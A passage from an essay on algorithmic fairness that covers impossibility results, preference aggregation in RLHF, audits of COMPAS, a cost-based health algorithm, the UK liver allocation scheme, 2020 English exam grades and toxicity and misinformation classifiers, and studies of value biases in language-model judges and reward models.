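Since perfect fairness by every measure is unattainable, it matters how large the violations have to be. For scores that are calibrated over the whole population, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) prove in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that a suitably weighted sum of a score's miscalibration within groups and its imbalance between groups equals the product of two numbers. The first is the score's mean squared error, a standard measure of inaccuracy, and the second is the difference between a group's share of the people who reoffend and its share of those who do not. They call this product the "total unfairness budget".

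An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, while halving the error halves the total unfairness. This weakens the common idea that developers must sacrifice accuracy for fairness. But the total can look small because imbalances in opposite directions cancel out, so a regulator would still need to examine each measure.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to change the base rates. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) point out that the earlier proofs treat people's behavior as fixed, although people respond to penalties and rewards. In their model, an institution first equalizes the error rates, partly by randomizing some verdicts. It then adjusts the fines or benefits attached to the verdicts until both groups behave alike, which makes the base rates equal and so the predictive values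 too. But two people from different groups may then face different penalties for the same verdict. Penn and Patty note that income-scaled fines already work this way, but a court that rejected unequal error rates might find unequal sentences at least as hard to defend.

A simpler method is to set a separate threshold for each group, which can equalize the error rates. Since a threshold reflects how bad each kind of mistake is, this means treating a false alarm as worse for one group than for the other. That may be reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports the philosopher Robert Long's argument that thresholds should differ when errors harm one group more than another. High bail, for instance, may do more damage to someone from a poorer group.

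### Whether every measure matters morally

The proofs create a moral dilemma only if fairness requires all of the conflicting measures. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that it does not. She considers equal predictive value, Northpointe's measure, a poor test of fairness because it concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. She gives more weight to the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants in ProPublica's data. But she treats unequal ratios only as a reason to suspect unfairness, such as bias in the data. The ratio also depends on the base rate. In the example of two groups with the same predictive value and false negative rate, it is 1 in the first group and 0.43 in the second.

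Hellman's distinction is hard to maintain in a courtroom, where a judge detains someone because of a belief about risk. If a flag meant a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in one group and 39 per cent in another, a judge who detained everyone flagged would be holding members of the second group on weaker evidence. They could fairly complain about how she treated them as well as what she believed.

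Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He imagines people who are each randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. Room A has 12 coins labelled 0.75 and 8 labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 labelled 0.6 and 10 labelled 0.4. If the coins land in line with their labels, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, the false negative rates are 10 and 40 per cent, and the positive predictive values are 75 and 60 per cent.

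Room B contains more close calls, but nobody has been unfair to anyone because of their room. Of the eleven measures Hedden considers, only calibration within groups is certain to hold in this example, and he concludes that fairness requires none of the other ten. He allows that a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong.

This is a good argument against defining fairness as equal error rates, but it is less helpful for judging COMPAS, because race, unlike a randomly assigned room, affects where people live, how closely the police watch them and what ends up on their records. Hedden acknowledges this difference. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarizes a reply in which she and three colleagues argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. David Grant has a related worry, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that a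 poor person who would never reoffend may have trouble proving it because she shares an address and other features with people who do.

Calibration alone also isn't enough to make a score fair. A score that gave every Black defendant 0.51 and every white defendant 0.39 would be calibrated within both groups in ProPublica's data, even though it would depend only on race. Hedden agrees that fairness probably requires more than calibration, such as keeping group membership out of the inputs.

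Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, questions the claim by calibration's defenders that it makes a score mean the same thing for members of different groups. Everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated within all of them. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica estimated that 47.5 per cent of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. A Black woman's score could therefore be about right for Black defendants but too high for women, and calibration by race gives a judge no reason to prefer the first reading.

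If Hedden is right, a court does not have to trade one requirement of fairness against another. It still has to decide which groups to check and where to set the threshold. It would also be relying on a moral argument for ignoring the other ten measures. The purpose of the score matters too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that only triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for detention, where each false positive means holding someone who would not have offended.

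### Combining people's preferences

A developer might try to avoid choosing a standard by asking people what they prefer. But people disagree, and combining their answers requires a rule. Developers of chatbots face this problem when they use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, then train a *reward model* to give the preferred answers higher scores, and finally train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The usual method, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends on their scores *u*:

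e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when people disagree, this method ranks answers as a *Borda count* does. Under this voting rule, a voter ranking three options gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last. Roughly speaking, training adjusts each answer's score until the model predicts as many wins for it as people gave it, so answers that win more comparisons get higher scores. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score, so real systems follow the rule only approximately.

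Suppose 60 per cent of people rank A over B over C, and 40 per cent rank B over C over A.

| Option | Points from the 60 per cent | Points from the 40 per cent | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. Those majorities are a case for A, but there is also a case for B, since nobody ranks it last and 40 per cent of people rank A last.

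The result also depends on which options the developer includes. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people can also influence the result by misreporting their views. If the 60 per cent who prefer A to B pretended to prefer C to B as well, A would win with 1.2 points, ahead of C with 1.0 and B with 0.8.

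Counting comparisons also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80 per cent of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain ten, mentioning it gives an average gain of 1.2 units, even though 80 per cent of users prefer the answer that leaves it out. The researchers proved that, in general, comparisons alone are not enough to determine which answer has the higher average benefit. They add that giving more weight to intense preferences can be dangerous, because some people with extreme preferences want harmful things.

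Developers can use other rules. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces training methods that approximate two of them. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, and the Kemeny rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual preferences. Both would rank A first in the example.

Majority voting can also produce a cycle instead of a ranking. If three equal groups rank A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general assumptions about preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the number of people grows. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings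 can do all of the following: always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, judge each pair only by how people rank that pair, and avoid letting one person decide everything.

Some defects are avoidable, however. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues on reward models that score answers by adding up a fixed set of features. Standard training can make such a model rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites later work showing that developers can prevent this by reweighting the training data. A developer who blames mathematics for a bad result should therefore be able to name the theorem and show that its conditions hold.

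*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) criticizes developers for treating how they reconcile conflicting preferences as a technical detail, which obscures a normative choice. None of the proofs requires developers to obscure that choice. A developer could announce its rule and collect enough comparisons on a sample of questions to find out where Borda and majority voting disagree. Courts could be equally open about risk scores. ProPublica calculated COMPAS's error rates without needing its formula, using only the scores and court records, which it could get because Florida has strong open-records laws.

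## Audits of scoring systems in public use

ProPublica's study of COMPAS was an audit, an examination of a working system by people who did not build it. Auditors have also examined programs that rank patients, allocate donated livers and filter speech. Some of the value choices they found were already public. For example, England's exam regulator had described its choice in a letter to a parliamentary committee a week before students received their grades.

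### Medical need measured by cost

American hospitals and insurers buy software that picks out patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its extra-care program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

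The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost was a reasonable proxy because sick people usually cost more and the hospital hoped to save money. But untreated illness adds little to cost. Someone who can't take time off work to see a specialist costs less than an equally sick patient who can.

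The researchers had the program's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They found almost no bias in costs. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 the next year and care for white patients cost $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, and tests for blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure showed the same pattern. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions. The program did not use race, but it reproduced that gap by predicting costs accurately.

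Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the top 3 per cent of scores.

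| What the model predicted | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This experiment is the best evidence that the target was responsible, because the researchers changed only the target. It does not show that counting conditions is the right way to measure need. Hospitals also assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care, and comparing the three models does not test that assumption.

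Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled in the program, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain that gap. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9 per cent. Enrollment also depended on other things, such as where a patient's doctor practiced, but the figures are consistent with the worry that operators pass on a standard without examining it.

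The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together with the researchers, it tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients by 84 per cent. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the finding comes from one algorithm at one academic medical center. The manufacturer's analysis partly addresses this concern, but it does not show how other hospitals used their scores.

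In October 2019 New York's regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that the program, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fox 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their letter, which called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Obermeyer and colleagues described releasing the improved target more widely as a goal, so their experiment does not show that hospitals received a better score.

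### Who gets a donated liver

Since March 2018 the United Kingdom has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to allocate most livers from donors who died of a brain injury. These make up about half of all livers from deceased donors. For each liver, a program scores the patients on the national list, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, had 781 people on its list on 31 March 2025.

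The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) describes how the health service considered giving livers to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most life from one. The service chose the last goal, which it calls benefit. For patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, the program compares predicted survival over five years with and without a transplant. The scheme also sets aside about a tenth of these livers, picked at random, for patients with other problems, such as intractable itching, and takes their waiting time into account.

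In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient charities explain that the scheme has a five-year limit because its designers lacked longer-term data when it began. The charities object that the limit makes the scheme underestimate the benefit to younger people, and they use an invented example with two patients to show how.

| | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
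| Years of life with a transplant | 40 | 12 |
| Gain within the first five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 40 − 3 = 37 | 12 − 1 = 11 |

The five-year rule gives the liver to the 65-year-old, while a lifetime rule gives it to the 30-year-old. The five-year rule treats everyone who survives five years after the operation the same, so if most transplants succeed, the ranking depends mainly on how soon each patient would die without one. A score meant to measure benefit then works much like a measure of need. A lifetime rule would not be neutral either, because it would favor the young, and the 65-year-old could reasonably object that she has only a year left without a transplant.

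The charities quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, who found that the formula's predicted benefit rises with age. Older patients who were not sick enough to qualify for the list scored higher than many younger patients with severe disease. The five-year limit alone does not easily explain this, because a patient with mild disease should have little to gain within five years. The result suggests that the formula also gives age too much weight when it predicts survival, which would be an error rather than a value choice.

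The case for the scheme is that, although livers shifted from younger to older patients after 2018, death rates became more equal across ages, and the charities accept that fewer people have died waiting. The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. In the years since, which include the pandemic, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The charities also want the score to count quality of life. One patient they quote waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year.

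NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula's estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. A full review followed, and in September 2025 PSC Support invited patients to hear the review's draft recommendations. The review recommended that the revised scheme not use age, which PSC Support strongly supports. NHS Blood and Transplant's medical director and senior managers make the final decision, according to the British Liver Trust. The existing scheme was still running in October 2025. Removing age from the formula would not by itself lengthen the five-year window. If the program predicted the same survival times from other information, the 65-year-old in the example would still come first.

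### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled the summer exams on 18 March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to find a way to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved. Schools submitted a predicted grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual and the exam boards developed a model that, for most classes, used the ranking but not the predicted grades.

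Ofqual's *Standardising grades in summer 2020* (2020) explains that exam boards used each school's past results in a subject to work out what share of its students should get each grade. They adjusted these shares for the current students' results in earlier exams, then assigned the grades in order of the students' ranking. Suppose 10 per cent of a school's chemistry students had received an A in the past, and the adjustment made no difference. In a class of 20, the top two would get an A. The student ranked third would get a lower grade even if she would have earned an A in the exam.

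In designing the model, Ofqual gave priority to keeping national results stable. In a letter of 6 August to the chair of the House of Commons education committee, Ofqual (2020) wrote that national results would be similar to the previous year's because the education secretary had directed it to maintain standards as far as possible. They would be slightly higher because Ofqual had chosen to "err on the side of leniency" where it had an option. Stable results help universities and employers compare applicants from different years and are fair to students who sat the exams a year earlier. But a model can still give many students the wrong grade when the national distribution is right.

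Ofqual had announced this choice, so outsiders did not have to infer it. It also published a long technical account, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, which includes its tests of the model's accuracy. Students discovered the effect when their A-level results arrived on 13 August. About 39 per cent of the grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. That figure does not measure the model's errors, because teachers tend to be optimistic. The advantage the model gave private schools was harder to defend. It relied on teachers' grades for very small classes, where past results were too few to be informative, and private schools have more such classes.

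Students had little chance to object. Under the rules set out in FE News' *Fairness in awarding* (2020), a student could ask the school to check its submission for errors but could not appeal against its judgment. The stated reason was that nobody was better placed than teachers to judge a student's likely grade. This seems inconsistent with using a model that replaced most teachers' grades, though Ofqual could answer that teachers know who is best in their class but not how the class compares with the rest of the country. A school could appeal if its past results were a poor guide to its current students' grades, for example because it had started admitting both boys and girls.

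After protests, the government abandoned the model's grades on 17 August. FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students received either the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths. This was also a value choice, because it protected students whom the model had underrated but made their grades harder to compare with those of other years. England did not use the model again. Teachers set the grades in 2021, and exams returned in 2022.

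### Toxic speech and the people who label it

Programs that filter online comments learn from examples that human raters have labelled toxic or harmless. Whoever hires the raters and combines their answers decides whose sense of offence counts. Researchers uncovered this choice by comparing how the programs treat different dialects.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews studies of programs that detect offensive or toxic language. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that programs trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The same year, Davidson and colleagues tested five classifiers, each trained on a different dataset, and all five flagged tweets in the dialect more often. Another team found that the accounts of many prominent drag queens scored as more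 toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because drag queens use mock insults to prepare one another for real ones.

The raters are partly the cause. When Sap's team told them which dialect a tweet was probably in, they were significantly less likely to call it offensive. In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist and, as Sabadin and colleagues note, less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the raters' own race did not affect how they rated the dialect, so hiring a more diverse group may not be enough. Familiarity with the dialect may matter more. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that raters who do not know the dialect are more likely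 to label it racist, and that experts and casual online workers have similar biases.

Developers often combine ratings by majority vote, which can hide such disagreements. Suppose ten people rate a comment, and the three who know the dialect all consider it friendly. If six of the other seven find it offensive, the comment gets the label "offensive" by six votes to four. The label given to the program doesn't show that everyone familiar with the dialect disagreed. Hiring a thousand raters with the same mix of backgrounds would produce the same label.

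Developers can reduce a hate speech detector's bias against African American English. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes an adversarial method that trains a program to detect toxic language while a second component is trained to identify the text's dialect from the program's internal representation. The program is penalized when the second component succeeds. This substantially reduced false alarms for African American English and barely affected how well the program detected hate speech. Such tests still measure performance by agreement with human raters, so the results don't establish whose judgment should count.

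The problem persists in newer systems. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for an online safety company, tested five openly available systems, including two current language models built to screen content, in eleven languages. They used examples in which the same word can be an attack or a sign of affection. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling harmful messages from harmless ones. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew.

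Sabadin and colleagues found that if auditors report only false alarms, the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated. A filter that never flags anything in a language has no false alarms, but it leaves speakers of that language without protection. An audit of wrongful removals should therefore count missed abuse as well.

### Choices made while building a misinformation classifier

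Misinformation classifiers need examples of true and false claims, and somebody has to decide which are which. In *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification*, Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023) recorded these choices as a team made them. For about eight months, two social scientists met regularly with two data scientists who were building a classifier for claims on Twitter, and all four co-wrote the study.

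The data scientists collected about 13,000 claims that 115 fact-checking organizations had investigated. They sorted the fact-checkers' verdicts, such as "mostly true" and "pants on fire", into "factual", "misinformation" and "other", then discarded the last group to leave two categories. They counted "half true" as misinformation, although they could have discarded those claims instead. They kept only claims on which the fact-checkers' verdicts were unanimous. That made the training data cleaner, but a platform that used the classifier would still have to deal with claims on which fact-checkers disagree.

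About 95 per cent of the claims in the finished dataset were misinformation, and only about 650 were factual, because fact-checkers spend most of their time on claims they suspect are false. A program that labelled everything misinformation would have been right 95 per cent of the time, so the team reported how well the classifier did on each category instead of its overall accuracy. The team considered adding articles from trusted news sources but worried that the program would learn to distinguish new data from old rather than true claims from false ones. Each decision had a sensible technical reason, but together they left few factual claims for training the classifier.

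Verdicts can also go out of date. For most of 2020, Western media dismissed the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2021 fact-checkers began to treat the question as open. During the controversy, Facebook automatically labelled a news article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, and corrected the label after the publisher complained. A classifier trained on the 2020 verdicts would keep applying them until somebody retrained it.

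The team published its data-collection code so others could inspect its decisions. Its classifier was a research project, and the study can't show how often any platform wrongly removed a post. One large source of such verdicts has since shrunk because Meta ended its U.S. fact-checking program in 2025.

### What auditors can find out

Most auditors have less access than Obermeyer and colleagues did. Companies usually keep their programs private, so outsiders can measure a disparity but have to guess what caused it. ProPublica could show that COMPAS made different errors for Black and white defendants, but it could not show which design decision caused the difference. The liver charities know about the five-year limit, but they say the weight given to each variable remains unclear.

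Even full access to a scoring system seldom reveals its developer's intent. The health program's developer might have chosen to predict cost to save money, because insurers already had the figures, or because other developers did the same. An actuarial society had judged ten widely used programs, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues treat the bias as inadvertent. There is much better evidence of the reasons behind the exam grades and the misinformation classifier, because the people who made those choices wrote their reasons down. New York's regulators did not think they needed to prove intent. That seems right for deciding whether to fix a score, though intent matters more when someone might be punished.

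Auditors also have to choose a standard. The health score treated Black and white patients alike when the researchers judged it by future costs. They found the unfairness when they compared patients' number of chronic conditions, a measure that gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. Their conclusion is hard to dismiss because laboratory tests supported it. Someone auditing the exam model would face a similar choice of standard, since its grades looked reasonable compared with the previous year's national results but harsh compared with the teachers' predictions.

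Published audits can't establish what proportion of scoring systems contain a value choice that most people would reject. Researchers study systems whose records they can obtain, often after someone has complained, and an audit that finds nothing wrong attracts less attention. COMPAS became famous through a news investigation and Houston's teacher scores through a lawsuit. These cases show that contestable value choices occur in very different fields. To estimate the proportion, auditors would have to examine a random sample of systems or every system of a given kind.

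### Whether a score is easier to audit than a person

Defenders of automated scoring can point out that these choices came to light because somebody had written them into a program. Obermeyer and colleagues trained the same kind of model on three definitions of need and compared the results, a test that nobody can run on a doctor. If the hospital had relied on doctors alone, Black patients might have missed out just as often, and there would have been no written cost target to find.

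British liver transplants allow a more direct comparison between a formula and doctors' judgment. The national formula does not cover livers from donors whose hearts had stopped. Those livers go to the nearest transplant center, and the British Liver Trust explains that the center's doctors decide who receives them. A researcher can count the recipients' ages, but cannot enter a hypothetical 30-year-old and see where she would rank, as is possible with the formula.

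This defence is persuasive about the weights behind a decision, but it goes too far if it implies that human judgment can't be audited. Sap's team revealed raters' habits by changing what it told them about a tweet. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients accepted more preventive care when the doctor was Black. Neither experiment needed a score, though both show an average effect rather than the rule that any one person follows.

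A written rule helps only those who can see it. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the scoring system was predicting cost because a hospital shared the records of almost 50,000 people. A patient who missed out on extra care could not have learned this from her own file.

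## Measuring the values of language models used as judges

A language model that grades essays or screens comments has no target that auditors could find and replace, as they could with the cost target in the American health program. Its developer has trained it on vast amounts of text, and whoever uses it as a judge describes the standard in ordinary words. To find out what standard it applies in practice, researchers have to give it cases and study its verdicts.

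### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, put a model called Delphi online and let visitors type in any action to receive a moral verdict. The developers had trained it on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments, many of them from American crowd workers. Delphi could take some context into account. It labeled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save your child okay, and killing one to please your child wrong.

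Visitors soon found verdicts that almost nobody would accept. Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, and being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a Black woman. The computer scientist Zeerak Talat and colleagues raised an objection that better accuracy would not have answered. They argued that the training data described what some people think, but the website presented the output as a judgment about what is right.

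The developers published a revised account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. They now described Delphi as predicting the moral judgments of American participants, and acknowledged its limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. This claim is more modest and easier to test, because it specifies whose judgments count as correct. By then, though, people could get moral verdicts by instructing a general-purpose model to act as a judge, without training a special one.

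### How a language-model judge and a reward model work

A *language-model judge* is a language model instructed to grade or compare texts, answers or actions. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) used several to check whether chatbots' answers respect the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They instructed each judge to act as a human-rights expert, listed principles such as dignity and non-discrimination, and specified the format of its verdict. The judge received one question and one chatbot's answer, and returned a label ("aligned" or "misaligned") and a rating from 1 to 9. It could not see the human experts' labels or its own earlier verdicts. Other judges receive two answers and pick the better one. Developers use language-model judges because human graders are scarce and expensive, according to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and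 Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026).

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to produce a score instead of text. In the idealized case, training a chatbot on these scores changes the probability that it gives answer *a* as follows:

P_new(a) = P_base(a) × e^(β × r(a)) / Z

Here P_base is the probability before training, r(a) is the reward model's score, β is how strongly training favours high scores, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to answer "freedom" or "love" when someone asks for the greatest thing in the world, and the reward model scores "freedom" one point higher. After training, the chatbot's users, who never see the score, will get the answer "freedom" 73 per cent of the time with β at 1 and 95 per cent of the time with β at 3.

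### Unreliable verdicts and value commitments

Language-model judges make some mistakes that have little to do with values. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several, including favouring answers that are longer, appear in a certain position or contain fake references. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small models on 49 cases about legal compliance. The models agreed with the answer key between 51.5 and 69.1 per cent of the time, and reordering the checklist questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points.

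Nobody who writes a rubric wants the order of the questions to matter, so these are errors by the evaluator's own standard. A user can detect a preference for the first answer by swapping the two answers and asking again. A normative commitment, such as a preference for frank advice over tactful advice, would stay the same after the swap. Length is harder to classify, because a preference for longer answers is a flaw when the extra words add nothing, but the choice between a thorough answer and a brief one depends partly on what the reader values.

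Methods can make judges more reliable without changing their values. Silva and colleagues review "meta-judges", models that assess other judges' verdicts, and report that one method raised precision on a standard test by more than 15 per cent. A meta-judge checks whether a verdict is coherent and follows the rubric, so if it interprets the rubric in the same way as the judge, it will approve the judge's verdict.

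Judges can also agree closely without being neutral. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judge models to score answers on a political scale, with positive numbers for the left. Their scores averaged 50 for a left-leaning answer, −62 for a right-leaning one, and 15.5 for one the researchers wrote to be balanced. Agreement was high throughout the study. The judges may have shared a tendency to score answers too far left, or the answer meant to be balanced may have leaned left. Deciding between these explanations requires an independent standard for the political center.

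### Value profiles of reward models

A reward model's scores depend on people's choices and, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, on a hidden voting rule. They also depend on the language model the developer started with. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes how to see this by scoring every possible one-word answer to a question. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For "the greatest thing ever", the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

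*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a general pattern. The study put 54 versions of such questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst, to ten leading reward models. It compared how the models ranked words for agency, such as "success", and words for communion, such as "friends". In answers about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was one of degree, because communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring answers in both groups. On average, those answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma group, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama group.

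To isolate the cause, the researchers trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped closing. With another dataset, they needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce it substantially. Another team had trained two models on more than 630,000 comparisons, using a method that preserves more of the base model, and those two still differed strikingly.

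This is good evidence that a developer can introduce a value preference just by choosing a base model, perhaps for its price or performance. A preference for freedom over love, for example, would influence any chatbot that learned from the scores, even if nobody involved shared it. Its effect on longer answers is less certain, since most of the evidence comes from single words.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score every possible answer to 493 survey questions, converted the scores into percentages and measured how closely these matched the answers of 60 demographic groups of Americans. Some models matched people in general much better than others did, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders). The models most closely matched people from the American South and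 people with less formal education. They matched groups with more extreme political views less well. Elle found no evidence that prompting could steer the models away from their biases.

The conversion into percentages makes these matches hard to interpret. If a reward model scores "yes" 0.2 points above "no", the method treats it as a population in which 55 per cent say yes. If the same model used a scale ten times as large, the gap would be 2 points and the figure 88 per cent, though its preferred answer would be the same. A model with small gaps between its scores will resemble any group whose members are evenly divided, which may partly explain why groups with extreme views matched less well.

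### A language model as an appeal judge

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 American federal judges and a group of law students had decided in earlier experiments. A military leader appealed his conviction for aiding war crimes. The experimenters varied whether a precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The sympathetic defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, while the unsympathetic one ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's character was meant to be legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four combinations 25 times.

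The precedent influenced GPT-4o, while the defendant's character made no significant difference. The reverse was true of the human judges. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so about 40 per cent of the time. The law students decided much as the model did. But GPT-4o did not follow precedent strictly, since it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent weighed against.

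Posner and Saran then tried to alter GPT-4o's approach by changing its instructions. When they told it to consider sympathy, its verdicts still did not differ significantly between the two defendants, and the verdicts no longer tracked the precedent. They also told it to decide like a legal realist, who holds that judges take account of policy and morality as well as legal rules. They did this in the version of the case where GPT-4o had always upheld the conviction, and it upheld the conviction again, giving policy reasons. The person who writes a model judge's instructions may therefore have less control over the standard it applies than one would expect from reading them.

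Posner and Saran reran the original experiment 14 times, mostly with newer models, and in 12 of the reruns the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some of the newer models did respond to sympathy. They suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the relevant details because it worked from summaries of the longest documents. That seems unlikely, since those details appeared in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

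The experiment can't show who judged better. Posner and Saran treat the resemblance to students as a sign that GPT-4o was worse, because few people think students make better judges than professionals. But the resemblance might only show that students and models both accept the official account of how judges should decide cases. A defendant whom judges find unlikeable would have good reason to prefer such a judge. The study also covers only one, unusual case, and 25 runs of one model are not comparable to 25 judges with different lives and opinions.

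### How a judge settles an unclear rubric

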